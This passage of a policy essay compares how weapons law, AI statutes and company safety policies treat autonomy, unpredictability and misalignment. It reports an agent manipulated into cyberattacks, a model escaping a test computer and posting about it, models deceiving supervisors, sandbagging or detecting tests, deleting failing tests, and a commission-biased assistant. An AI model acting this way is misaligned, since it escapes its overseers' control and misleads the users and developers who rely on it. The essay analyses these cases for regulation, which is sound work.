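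Its best-known requirement is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The think tank CNAS (2023) calls this phrase a centrepiece of the American position at the UN. A participant in the 2023 update wrote in War on the Rocks that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop for each use of force. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* describes the phrase as a flexible standard, under which people must be able to understand the system, and intervene in and override it when necessary. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepts that the phrase reflects the value of human judgment, but criticises the department for leaving its meaning ambiguous.

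The directive deals with unpredictability separately, through testing. Tests must include an analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour and give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". A weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request more input from an operator.

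Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. If the algorithms, targets or intended surroundings later change substantially, the weapon needs a new review. Supervised systems that defend ships or bases against incoming attacks are exempt if they don't target people. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review for urgent military need.

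| | ICRC position | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Allowed against objects, with supervision and other limits | Allowed, with "appropriate levels of human judgment" |
| Unpredictability | Banned if people can't "sufficiently" predict the effects | Reduced by testing until there is "sufficient confidence" |
| Targeting people | Banned for autonomous weapons | Allowed, subject to the law of war and senior review |

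Neither text gives a number for "sufficient". Even if a commander accepted one mistaken attack in 1,000, it would take about 3,000 trials without a mistaken attack to show that rate by testing alone, and the results might not hold if the enemy later changed its tactics.

### How a weapon works and what it does in a given place

Arthur Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes technical from operational predictability. A weapon is technically predictable if it performs as well in use as it did in testing, and operationally predictable if people can anticipate its individual actions. A drone that maps tunnels may work perfectly every time, but nobody can predict which way it will turn because nobody knows what it will find there. According to UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines*, which announced the study, earlier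 discussions had not made clear how to measure or enforce an appropriate level of predictability.

A commander also needs to predict a weapon's effects, which depend on where it is used. Suppose a drone recognises 99% of enemy tanks, mistakes 1% of civilian trucks for tanks, and attacks everything it identifies as a tank. The table shows the average results in three places, with a higher error rate in the last.

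| Place | Tanks present | Trucks present | Tanks attacked | Trucks attacked | Share of attacks on civilians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest battlefield | 100 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 1% |
| Highway behind the front | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 91% |
| Desert battlefield, 10% of trucks mistaken | 100 | 100 | 99 | 10 | 9% |

The drone works exactly as well on the highway as in the forest, but nine in ten of its attacks there hit civilians because almost all the traffic is civilian. To foresee this, an army would have needed to count the traffic as well as test the drone's error rates.

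The drone itself performs worse in the desert. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) gives the example of a targeting model that learned to recognise vehicles in forests but misidentifies them in deserts. More testing in deserts could reveal that problem and help to fix it. In the highway case, the ICRC's proposed limit on use near civilians would help more than modestly improving the drone.

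### The landmine

A landmine is about the simplest weapon that could count as autonomous. Its only sensor is a pressure plate, and its target profile is anything heavy enough to press the plate down. Once buried, it fits the ICRC's description because it applies force in response to its surroundings without human intervention. Directive 3000.09 excludes mines by name. Without that exclusion, lawyers could argue about whether a mine "selects" targets, since the directive defines target selection as identifying a target, and a pressure plate can't tell a soldier from a farmer.

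An engineer can predict the mechanism almost perfectly, since a working mine explodes if someone treads on it. But the soldier who buried it can't predict who that will be. All of this uncertainty comes from the surroundings. Invented figures for one mine on one road illustrate this, on the assumption that everyone who passes is equally likely to tread on it.

| When | Civilians among those who pass | Lowest Brier loss when forecasting whether the victim is a civilian |
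|---|---|---|
| The army has closed the road to civilians | 2% | 0.02 |
| Refugees and soldiers share the road | 50% | 0.25 |
| Ten years after the war | 99% | 0.01 |

The mine is the same in every row. Its effects are least predictable in the middle row and most harmful in the last, where the victim will predictably be a civilian. A rule against only unpredictable effects would therefore not address the most familiar objection to landmines. The ICRC's separate ban on autonomous weapons that target people would cover an anti-personnel mine in all three rows.

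The timing of the explosion is also uncertain. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each day that somebody steps on the mine, the chance that it explodes is 3% within 30 days and 97% within ten years. A mine that disables itself after a month is therefore much less dangerous, even though its trigger is no more selective.

Governments have already written rules like these. A 1996 protocol to the UN convention broadly requires armies either to fence, mark and guard their anti-personnel mines or to use mines that destroy or disable themselves. A fence limits who can reach a mine, and a timer limits how long it stays dangerous. The 1997 Ottawa treaty bans anti-personnel mines entirely for its member countries.

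An army also doesn't want its enemy to predict where the mines are, but it can keep a map for itself and for the people who later clear the field.

### Commander's intent and the law

In this debate, the closest thing to misalignment is a weapon departing from its commander's intent or from the law. Directive 3000.09 calls much of this "unintended engagement", which it defines as force against people or things that those in charge of the weapon "did not intend to be the targets" of an American operation. The definition includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

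Intent and law can conflict. If a commander orders a drone to attack prisoners and it does, the attack is a war crime but not an unintended engagement, because the prisoners were the intended target. A different paragraph of the directive covers such cases by requiring the people who authorise and operate weapons to follow the law of war. Conversely, if a drone destroyed an enemy truck that its commander wanted to follow to a hidden base, the attack could be lawful but contrary to the commander's intent.

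An unintended engagement is also an event that can occur without misalignment, which is a tendency in the agent. The directive lists human error, software faults, jamming and decoys among the possible causes. A drone that attacks a bus because the enemy has disguised it as a missile launcher is mistaken but need not be misaligned, and a mine hardly has an aim that could be misaligned. The distinction will matter more as armies use agents that plan their own missions. For example, an agent trained to maximise confirmed hits might learn to prefer targets that are easy to confirm over those that matter, and better sensors would not correct that.

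In its directive, the Department of Defense asks developers to reduce unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, rather than to eliminate them. It notes that this does not mean never attacking anything. A weapon that never fired would cause no unintended engagements, but it would be useless to its commander.

### Objections to a ban

Opponents of a new treaty, including the United States and Russia at the UN talks, often argue that existing law is enough. Humanitarian law already prohibits indiscriminate attacks, and the ICRC gives indiscriminate effects as a main reason for banning unpredictable weapons, so its proposed ban on them partly restates the law. But under existing law, each government judges its own weapons, usually in secret. An explicit ban would at least require all of them to consider whether they can predict a weapon's effects.

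In a 2018 paper for the talks, the United States also argued that autonomy can protect civilians. Its examples included munitions that destroy or disable themselves and weapons that home in on their targets more accurately. This is a strong argument against banning autonomy as such. It gives little support to weapons with unpredictable effects, because an army that can't predict what a weapon will hit can't show that the weapon spares civilians.

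In 2017 Russia objected that nobody could clearly separate military from civilian work on autonomous systems, and that people didn't yet understand such weapons well enough to ban them. Definitions remain an obstacle, and the Congressional Research Service notes that international forums have not agreed on one for lethal autonomous weapons. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) finds the same confusion over what "autonomous weapons" means as the Pentagon adds AI to its own weapons.

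China has supported a ban in principle but defined the banned weapons narrowly. Its 2018 position paper for the talks listed five basic characteristics: the weapon is lethal, no human intervenes at any stage, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns in ways that may exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five, an army can avoid the ban by adding an off-switch, however unpredictable the weapon's effects are. The ICRC's proposal, by contrast, would ban an autonomous weapon for unpredictable effects alone.

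### The talks in November 2026

The convention's members met in Geneva in November 2026 for a review conference, where they could have agreed to start negotiating a treaty. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported on 16 November that a dispute over the rights of observers had disrupted the meeting. By the meeting's midpoint, 98 states supported a legally binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention works by consensus, so a few members can block negotiations even if a large majority wants them.

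On 20 November the conference decided that a group of experts should continue drafting rules until 2028. The members did not agree to negotiate a new protocol, and left the experts to recommend whether the rules should be legally binding (日本時事新聞, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず*, 2026). The ICRC (2026) had called in March for urgent new law with both prohibitions and restrictions.

The same month, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". According to Voice of America, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement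 after the talks included that agreement.

These statements address autonomy but not predictability. An officer who approves every attack that an AI recommends is involved in each decision, but may not know how often the recommendations are wrong. Bessent's version is also ambiguous. It could require a person to approve each attack, which would go further than Directive 3000.09, or only to launch the weapon, in which case even a landmine would meet the requirement because a soldier buries it.

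## What laws and company thresholds measure

The European Union, California and New York all use the word "autonomy" in their legal definitions of AI, but none sets a level of autonomy at which extra duties begin. Most duties depend on what a system is for, how much computing power was used to train it, or its developer's revenue. Companies' safety policies come closer to measuring autonomy, although their thresholds mostly measure capability.

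### The EU's definition of AI

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers machine-based systems "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) interpret this phrase using one of the Act's explanatory recitals, which mentions both "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and a capability to operate without human intervention. The definition therefore combines how much independence people give a system with what the system is able to do, which Zheng and colleagues rate on separate scales.

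The requirement excludes only fully manual systems. A system meets it even if a person types in every input, as long as nobody controls or exactly specifies the output. A chatbot therefore meets it, and so does the repair agent, whether the agent works alone all night or a programmer approves every edit.

The Act also requires that a system infer how to generate its outputs, and this requirement excludes far more systems. A thermostat can run for years without anyone touching it, but the Act doesn't cover it because people wrote the rule it follows.

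The definition also touches on the other two properties but requires neither. An AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", meaning it may keep learning in use and later respond differently to the same input. The European Commission treats adaptiveness as optional and distinct from autonomy. Adaptiveness also differs from unpredictability, since a language model can give varying answers after its developer has stopped training it.

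On misalignment, the recital notes that a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose. In the Commission's harmless example, an office assistant's objective is to answer questions accurately, while its purpose is to help a department with its work. But the boat that circled for points in CoastRunners would also fit this description.

The Act's heavier duties depend largely on whether people use a system in one of its listed high-risk areas. The Commission calls the level of autonomy an important consideration when a provider plans human oversight, so autonomy affects which safeguards a provider chooses more than whether it needs them. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

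### The EU code of practice

Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can follow a voluntary code to comply with their duties under the Act. An appendix to the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI) separates the three properties better than any of the other laws and policies discussed here. It lists possible sources of large-scale risk under several headings, including these:

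| Heading | Relevant entries |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | "capabilities to operate autonomously"; "capabilities to evade human oversight" |
| Propensities | "misalignment with human intent"; "misalignment with human values"; "lack of performance reliability" |
| Affordances (a model's means of acting) and other sources | "access to tools"; "level of human oversight (e.g. degree of model autonomy)" |

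Autonomy appears twice, as an ability and as an arrangement. Unpredictability appears only as unreliability, which is a little different, because an agent that fails every time is unreliable but easy to predict.

The code's thresholds don't preserve this separation. Companies that sign must define risk tiers, which are levels of risk with matching safeguards. According to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, these tiers are "defined in terms of model capabilities, and may additionally incorporate model propensities". Companies must therefore include capabilities but can leave out propensities, even for loss of control, a risk that the code traces partly to misalignment.

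Suppose two models score equally on every capability test, but one tries to mislead its supervisors in 1 of every 1,000 jobs and the other in 1 of every 20. A company that defines its tiers only by capabilities would put both models in the same tier. The code does require companies to assess propensities where they are relevant to a risk, and to consider how probable the risk is when deciding whether it is acceptable. So a company should notice the difference, but there is no fixed level at which it must respond.

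The code also exempts developers from giving independent evaluators access to a model after release if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. A model qualifies if it raises no materially different risk scenarios, scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, and has no *known* differences, including in its propensities, that would materially increase the risk. A less capable but more misaligned model could qualify if nobody had noticed the misalignment, and independent evaluators are among the people most likely to notice it.

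### California and New York

California's SB 53 (September 2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places further duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Neither threshold measures autonomy, unpredictability or misalignment.

The three properties matter more in the law's definition of a catastrophic risk. This is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve at least one of the following:

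- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The weapons clause concerns capability and the one on unsupervised conduct concerns autonomy. Evading control is the closest to misalignment.

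The autonomy clause could be hard to apply. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated the coding agent Claude Code into attacking roughly 30 targets, and the agent did about 80% to 90% of the work autonomously. If a similar attack caused $1 billion of damage, lawyers could argue about whether the humans' remaining 10% to 20% amounted to meaningful oversight. If the hackers had approved every step, the clause wouldn't apply, though the damage would be the same. Prosecutors can already charge people who direct an attack, which is one defence of the clause, but the clause still makes what a developer has to plan for depend partly on how closely criminals supervise their agents.

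California's definition of catastrophic risk covers only "foreseeable" risks, so it excludes a risk that nobody could have foreseen. The Red Cross proposal on weapons treats unpredictability the opposite way, because it would ban weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently predict. California's exclusion may matter little in practice, since a developer can foresee a kind of harm, such as an attack on a power grid, without predicting the particular attack.

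Developers must also report "critical safety incidents". Three of the four kinds require actual harm. The fourth occurs when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. This is the closest the California law comes to testing directly for misalignment, and it applies however closely people supervise the model. It doesn't cover a model that deceives only its user, for example by claiming to have read files that it skipped.

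An earlier State Senate version of New York's RAISE Act defined safety incidents more broadly, including a frontier model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". That wording treats acting unasked as a sign of danger. But a user may be glad when an agent restarts a crashed payment page without being asked, and an agent can also do harm while carrying out a request, for example by deleting a failing test during a repair. The text limited this problem by requiring demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

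The enacted definition no longer includes that clause. The amending act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed and replaced the 2025 article. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The definitions in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), which take effect on 1 January 2027, list the same four kinds of incident as California's.

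The change would affect cases like the unrequested public posts in which an early version of Claude Mythos Preview described its escape from a test computer. Under the old wording, Anthropic might have had to report the posts if they showed an increased risk of critical harm. They probably wouldn't count under the new wording, since nobody was hurt and the posts were not an attempt to deceive Anthropic. New York requires reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, but this deadline applies only to events that meet the definition.

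Both states also require large developers to publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The developers choose those thresholds themselves.

### Anthropic's thresholds

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has a threshold called "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", which a model can reach without being misaligned. The threshold applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". Together, these properties must make it plausible that the system could carry out seriously harmful sabotage if something directed it towards that goal.

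Propensity becomes relevant only after a model reaches the threshold. The developer should then make a strong argument that its systems won't carry out such sabotage. It could show that they lack the propensity to deceive people, that they lack the necessary skill, or that monitoring and restrictions would stop them. This order is sensible because a model's aims matter more once it can do serious damage. But it is hard to prove anything about those aims, and Anthropic acknowledges that its models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests.

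Another threshold concerns AI research and development. A model can reach it in either of two ways:

- It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five.
- Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress.

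Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year multiplies the effective scale of AI training by 9, so a year at double the rate multiplies it by 81. Anthropic clarified this in an earlier update, after readers pointed out that the wording could also mean doubling researchers' productivity. That threshold would be much easier to meet, since researchers who work twice as fast don't necessarily make progress twice as fast.

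Replacing the whole research staff would require great capability and, in practice, probably a lot of autonomy. The test based on progress measures none of the three properties. Anthropic would meet the threshold if progress doubled because of AI, even if people approved every experiment.

Anthropic judges whether progress has doubled by comparing it with two rates, both without significant help from AI: the rate it would expect, and the fastest it has observed over at least three generations of models, so a single unusually good release doesn't set the baseline. The comparison covers AI capabilities as a whole, so doubled progress on one kind of task wouldn't be enough.

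The threshold includes expected progress, so whether a company has met it depends partly on who is forecasting. Two companies with the same models could reach different answers in good faith. But counting expected progress also lets a company prepare before the faster progress arrives.

Reaching the threshold calls for safeguards against several dangers. Anthropic's plans include ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and outside review of its risk reports. It also recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that their models don't have dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves. Anthropic says it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

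### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also began with thresholds for autonomy and later gave more weight to AI research. The first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, tracked "model autonomy" as a risk category. The April 2025 revision tracks AI self-improvement instead and moves long-range autonomy to a list of areas for further research. A model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as an excellent mid-career engineer assigned to assist each of them would have in 2024. A model can give that much help under close supervision, so this level measures usefulness more than autonomy.

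Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* originally had an autonomy level for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself. The September 2025 version has levels for models that substantially accelerate AI development or can automate the work of a research team. It also includes an exploratory approach to misalignment, based on whether a model can reason well enough to undermine human control. Like Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems, this approach measures what a model could do if it had a harmful goal.

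Feng and colleagues criticised earlier company thresholds for depending on whether an agent could complete certain tasks by itself. Suppose one agent can earn money alone, while another needs a user to click "approve" once. Only the first meets such a threshold, but the risks are similar because the click is easy to get. Thresholds based on research speed partly avoid this problem, since they measure progress no matter who approved the steps.

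### Two misclassified agents

Treating autonomy as a measure of danger can make an agent seem either more or less dangerous than it is. Liu and colleagues' ARC framework, which companies can use to sort their agents by risk, can lead to both mistakes. Reviewers score an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, reversibility and the sensitivity of its data, but no dimension measures predictability or misalignment. The framework classes an agent as high-risk if it scores 3 on any dimension or is at the observer level of Feng and colleagues' scale.

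The first of two invented agents is a filing agent that works overnight with nobody watching. It copies scanned invoices into folders by supplier and date and leaves the originals where they were. Its owner knows from long experience that it misfiles about one invoice in 1,000.

A purchasing assistant recommends office supplies from the company's catalogue, and an employee approves every order. Its maker trained it to maximise commissions, so it slightly favours suppliers that pay them. The table shows plausible scores.

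| Dimension | Filing agent | Purchasing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 3 | 1 |
| Authority to act | 2 | 1 |
| Sensitivity of data | 2 | 1 |
| Each of the other nine | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 |
| Risk tier | High | Low |

The filing agent needs the most rigorous controls, including third-party validation, although its mistakes are predictable and easy to correct. The purchasing assistant needs only standard controls, such as documentation and logs. If it adds an average of $4 to each of 50,000 orders a year, the company spends an extra $200,000. The employee who approves the orders sees one reasonable recommendation at a time and may never notice the pattern. A reviewer who already knew about the bias might raise some of the scores, but the scoring doesn't prompt anyone to look for it.

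Liu and colleagues let a single high score decide the tier so that averaging can't hide a serious risk. That reasoning is good when the high score is for irreversible actions, but less convincing when it is for autonomy alone. The company could also move the filing agent down to medium risk by paying somebody to approve every copy, which would take up a reviewer's attention and prevent almost no harm.

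Real chatbots that flatter their users, like those Phan and colleagues tested, would be just as easy to miss.

### Certificates and profiles

Feng and colleagues propose that independent bodies issue "autonomy certificates". A certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, instructions, tools and surroundings. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The certifying body, which might be a government institute, a non-profit organisation or a company, would then run its own private tests. Other developers and agents could read the certificate before working with the agent.

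Certificates would let customers know how often an agent will ask before acting, which they can't easily tell from a product's description. They would also show when conditions had changed. If the company gave its repair agent a new tool for editing the customer database, the developer would have to renew the certificate, though a small change might need only a quick review.

A certificate for the purchasing assistant would correctly record that it has little autonomy, but buyers might take that as a sign of safety. Feng and colleagues themselves warn that a misaligned agent could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. The certified level would then still be formally correct, but the agent would have more autonomy in practice. A useful certificate would also have to state whether the supervisor is a person or another AI.

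A profile describes an agent on several dimensions instead of giving it one level. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use four: autonomy, efficacy (how much the agent can affect its surroundings), the complexity of its goals, and its generality. They profile AlphaGo, an early version of ChatGPT, Claude with tools, and a Waymo car. They argue that rules that ignore such differences create either "unnecessary barriers or dangerous oversight gaps", much the same two errors as in the ARC example.

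A profile would show that the filing agent's high autonomy comes with narrow goals and little effect on anything else. It would reveal less about the purchasing assistant, because misalignment is not one of the four dimensions, and neither is predictability. A regulator could add both, but would still have to turn the profile into a decision. ARC loses most of the detail in its profile when it reduces the twelve scores to one of three tiers.

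### A trigger for each property

A regulator or company could instead set a separate trigger for each property and match the safeguards to it. For example:

| Property | Possible trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Many consequential actions take effect without a person's approval | Limit permissions, keep logs, provide a way to stop the agent |
| Unpredictability | A stated observer's forecasts of a stated outcome are too inaccurate | Narrow the operating envelope or test more |
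| Misalignment | The agent breaks rules when this serves its apparent goal | Investigate, monitor, restrict access, retrain or replace the agent |

The filing agent would trigger only the first row, and the purchasing assistant only the last. The company would then focus on the assistant's recommendations instead of paying someone to approve copies of invoices.

Zheng and colleagues offer a partial model for this, since their reviewers lower an agent's permitted autonomy until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is still too high at the lowest level, the company shouldn't deploy the agent without redesigning it. The redesign step matters for the purchasing assistant because it already only gives advice. Reducing its autonomy further would do little good, so the company would have to correct the bias or find another assistant.

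Separate limits on autonomy and misbehaviour can miss risky combinations of the two. Suppose the limits are 50% for unsupervised actions and 1% for jobs in which an agent misbehaves. Agent X is unsupervised 40% of the time and misbehaves in 0.9% of jobs. Agent Y is unsupervised 60% of the time and misbehaves in 0.01%. If supervision doesn't affect their behaviour, agent X misbehaves unsupervised in 0.36% of jobs and agent Y in 0.006%. Agent X does so 60 times as often, but only agent Y exceeds a limit. A workable scheme would therefore also need a limit on the combined risk. Rabanser and colleagues similarly recommend stricter reliability requirements for more autonomous agents.

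### The case for a crude threshold

Separate triggers also require measurements that nobody can yet make well, particularly of misalignment. Nobody can check before training whether a model will be misaligned. A threshold such as 10²⁶ computing operations is crude, but a developer can calculate before training whether a model will reach it. For example, 20,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ useful operations a second reach 10²⁶ in about 58 days. An outsider who knew the number of chips and how long they ran could roughly check the result.

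California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions of the models and developers it covers. The department must consider how early a developer can tell whether the law applies, how simple the decision is, and whether outsiders can verify it.

Capability is harder to measure than computing power but easier to measure than propensity. A tester who wants to know whether a model can break into a network can give it better tools, clearer instructions and more attempts, and one success proves that it can. The same help would spoil a test of whether the model *tends* to break into networks. A propensity test may also mislead because the model may behave better if it suspects it is being tested. In a capability test, a model may fail on purpose to hide what it can do, but testers can at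 least reasonably respond by pushing it harder.

Even a fairly good test of propensity would make many mistakes if dangerous models were rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 models are seriously misaligned, and a test detects 70% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the others. It would flag 14 misaligned models and 98 aligned ones, so a law that banned every flagged model would ban seven aligned models for each misaligned one. A law that exempted every model that passed would exempt the 6 misaligned models the test missed. The test would still be useful for deciding which models to investigate further.

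But crude thresholds become outdated. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code assumed that the systemic-risk duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's text, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. They suggested raising the threshold, letting companies contest the presumption quickly, or using measures other than computing power, including capability.

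New York's lawmakers have replaced a definition of large developers based on computing power with one based on revenue, Morrison Foerster reports. Revenue is an even weaker indicator of how a model behaves, but it is a reasonable guide to which companies can afford the extra paperwork.

A crude threshold works best for deciding who has to investigate, because a mistake then only means that the developer of an aligned model has to run some tests and write a report. It works badly for judging the model itself. SB 53 mostly uses its thresholds to decide who has to investigate, since developers above them have to publish information, assess risks and report incidents, but don't have to stop. The law's list of reportable incidents is weaker. It determines what the state learns about misalignment in use, but the annual review of definitions doesn't cover it.
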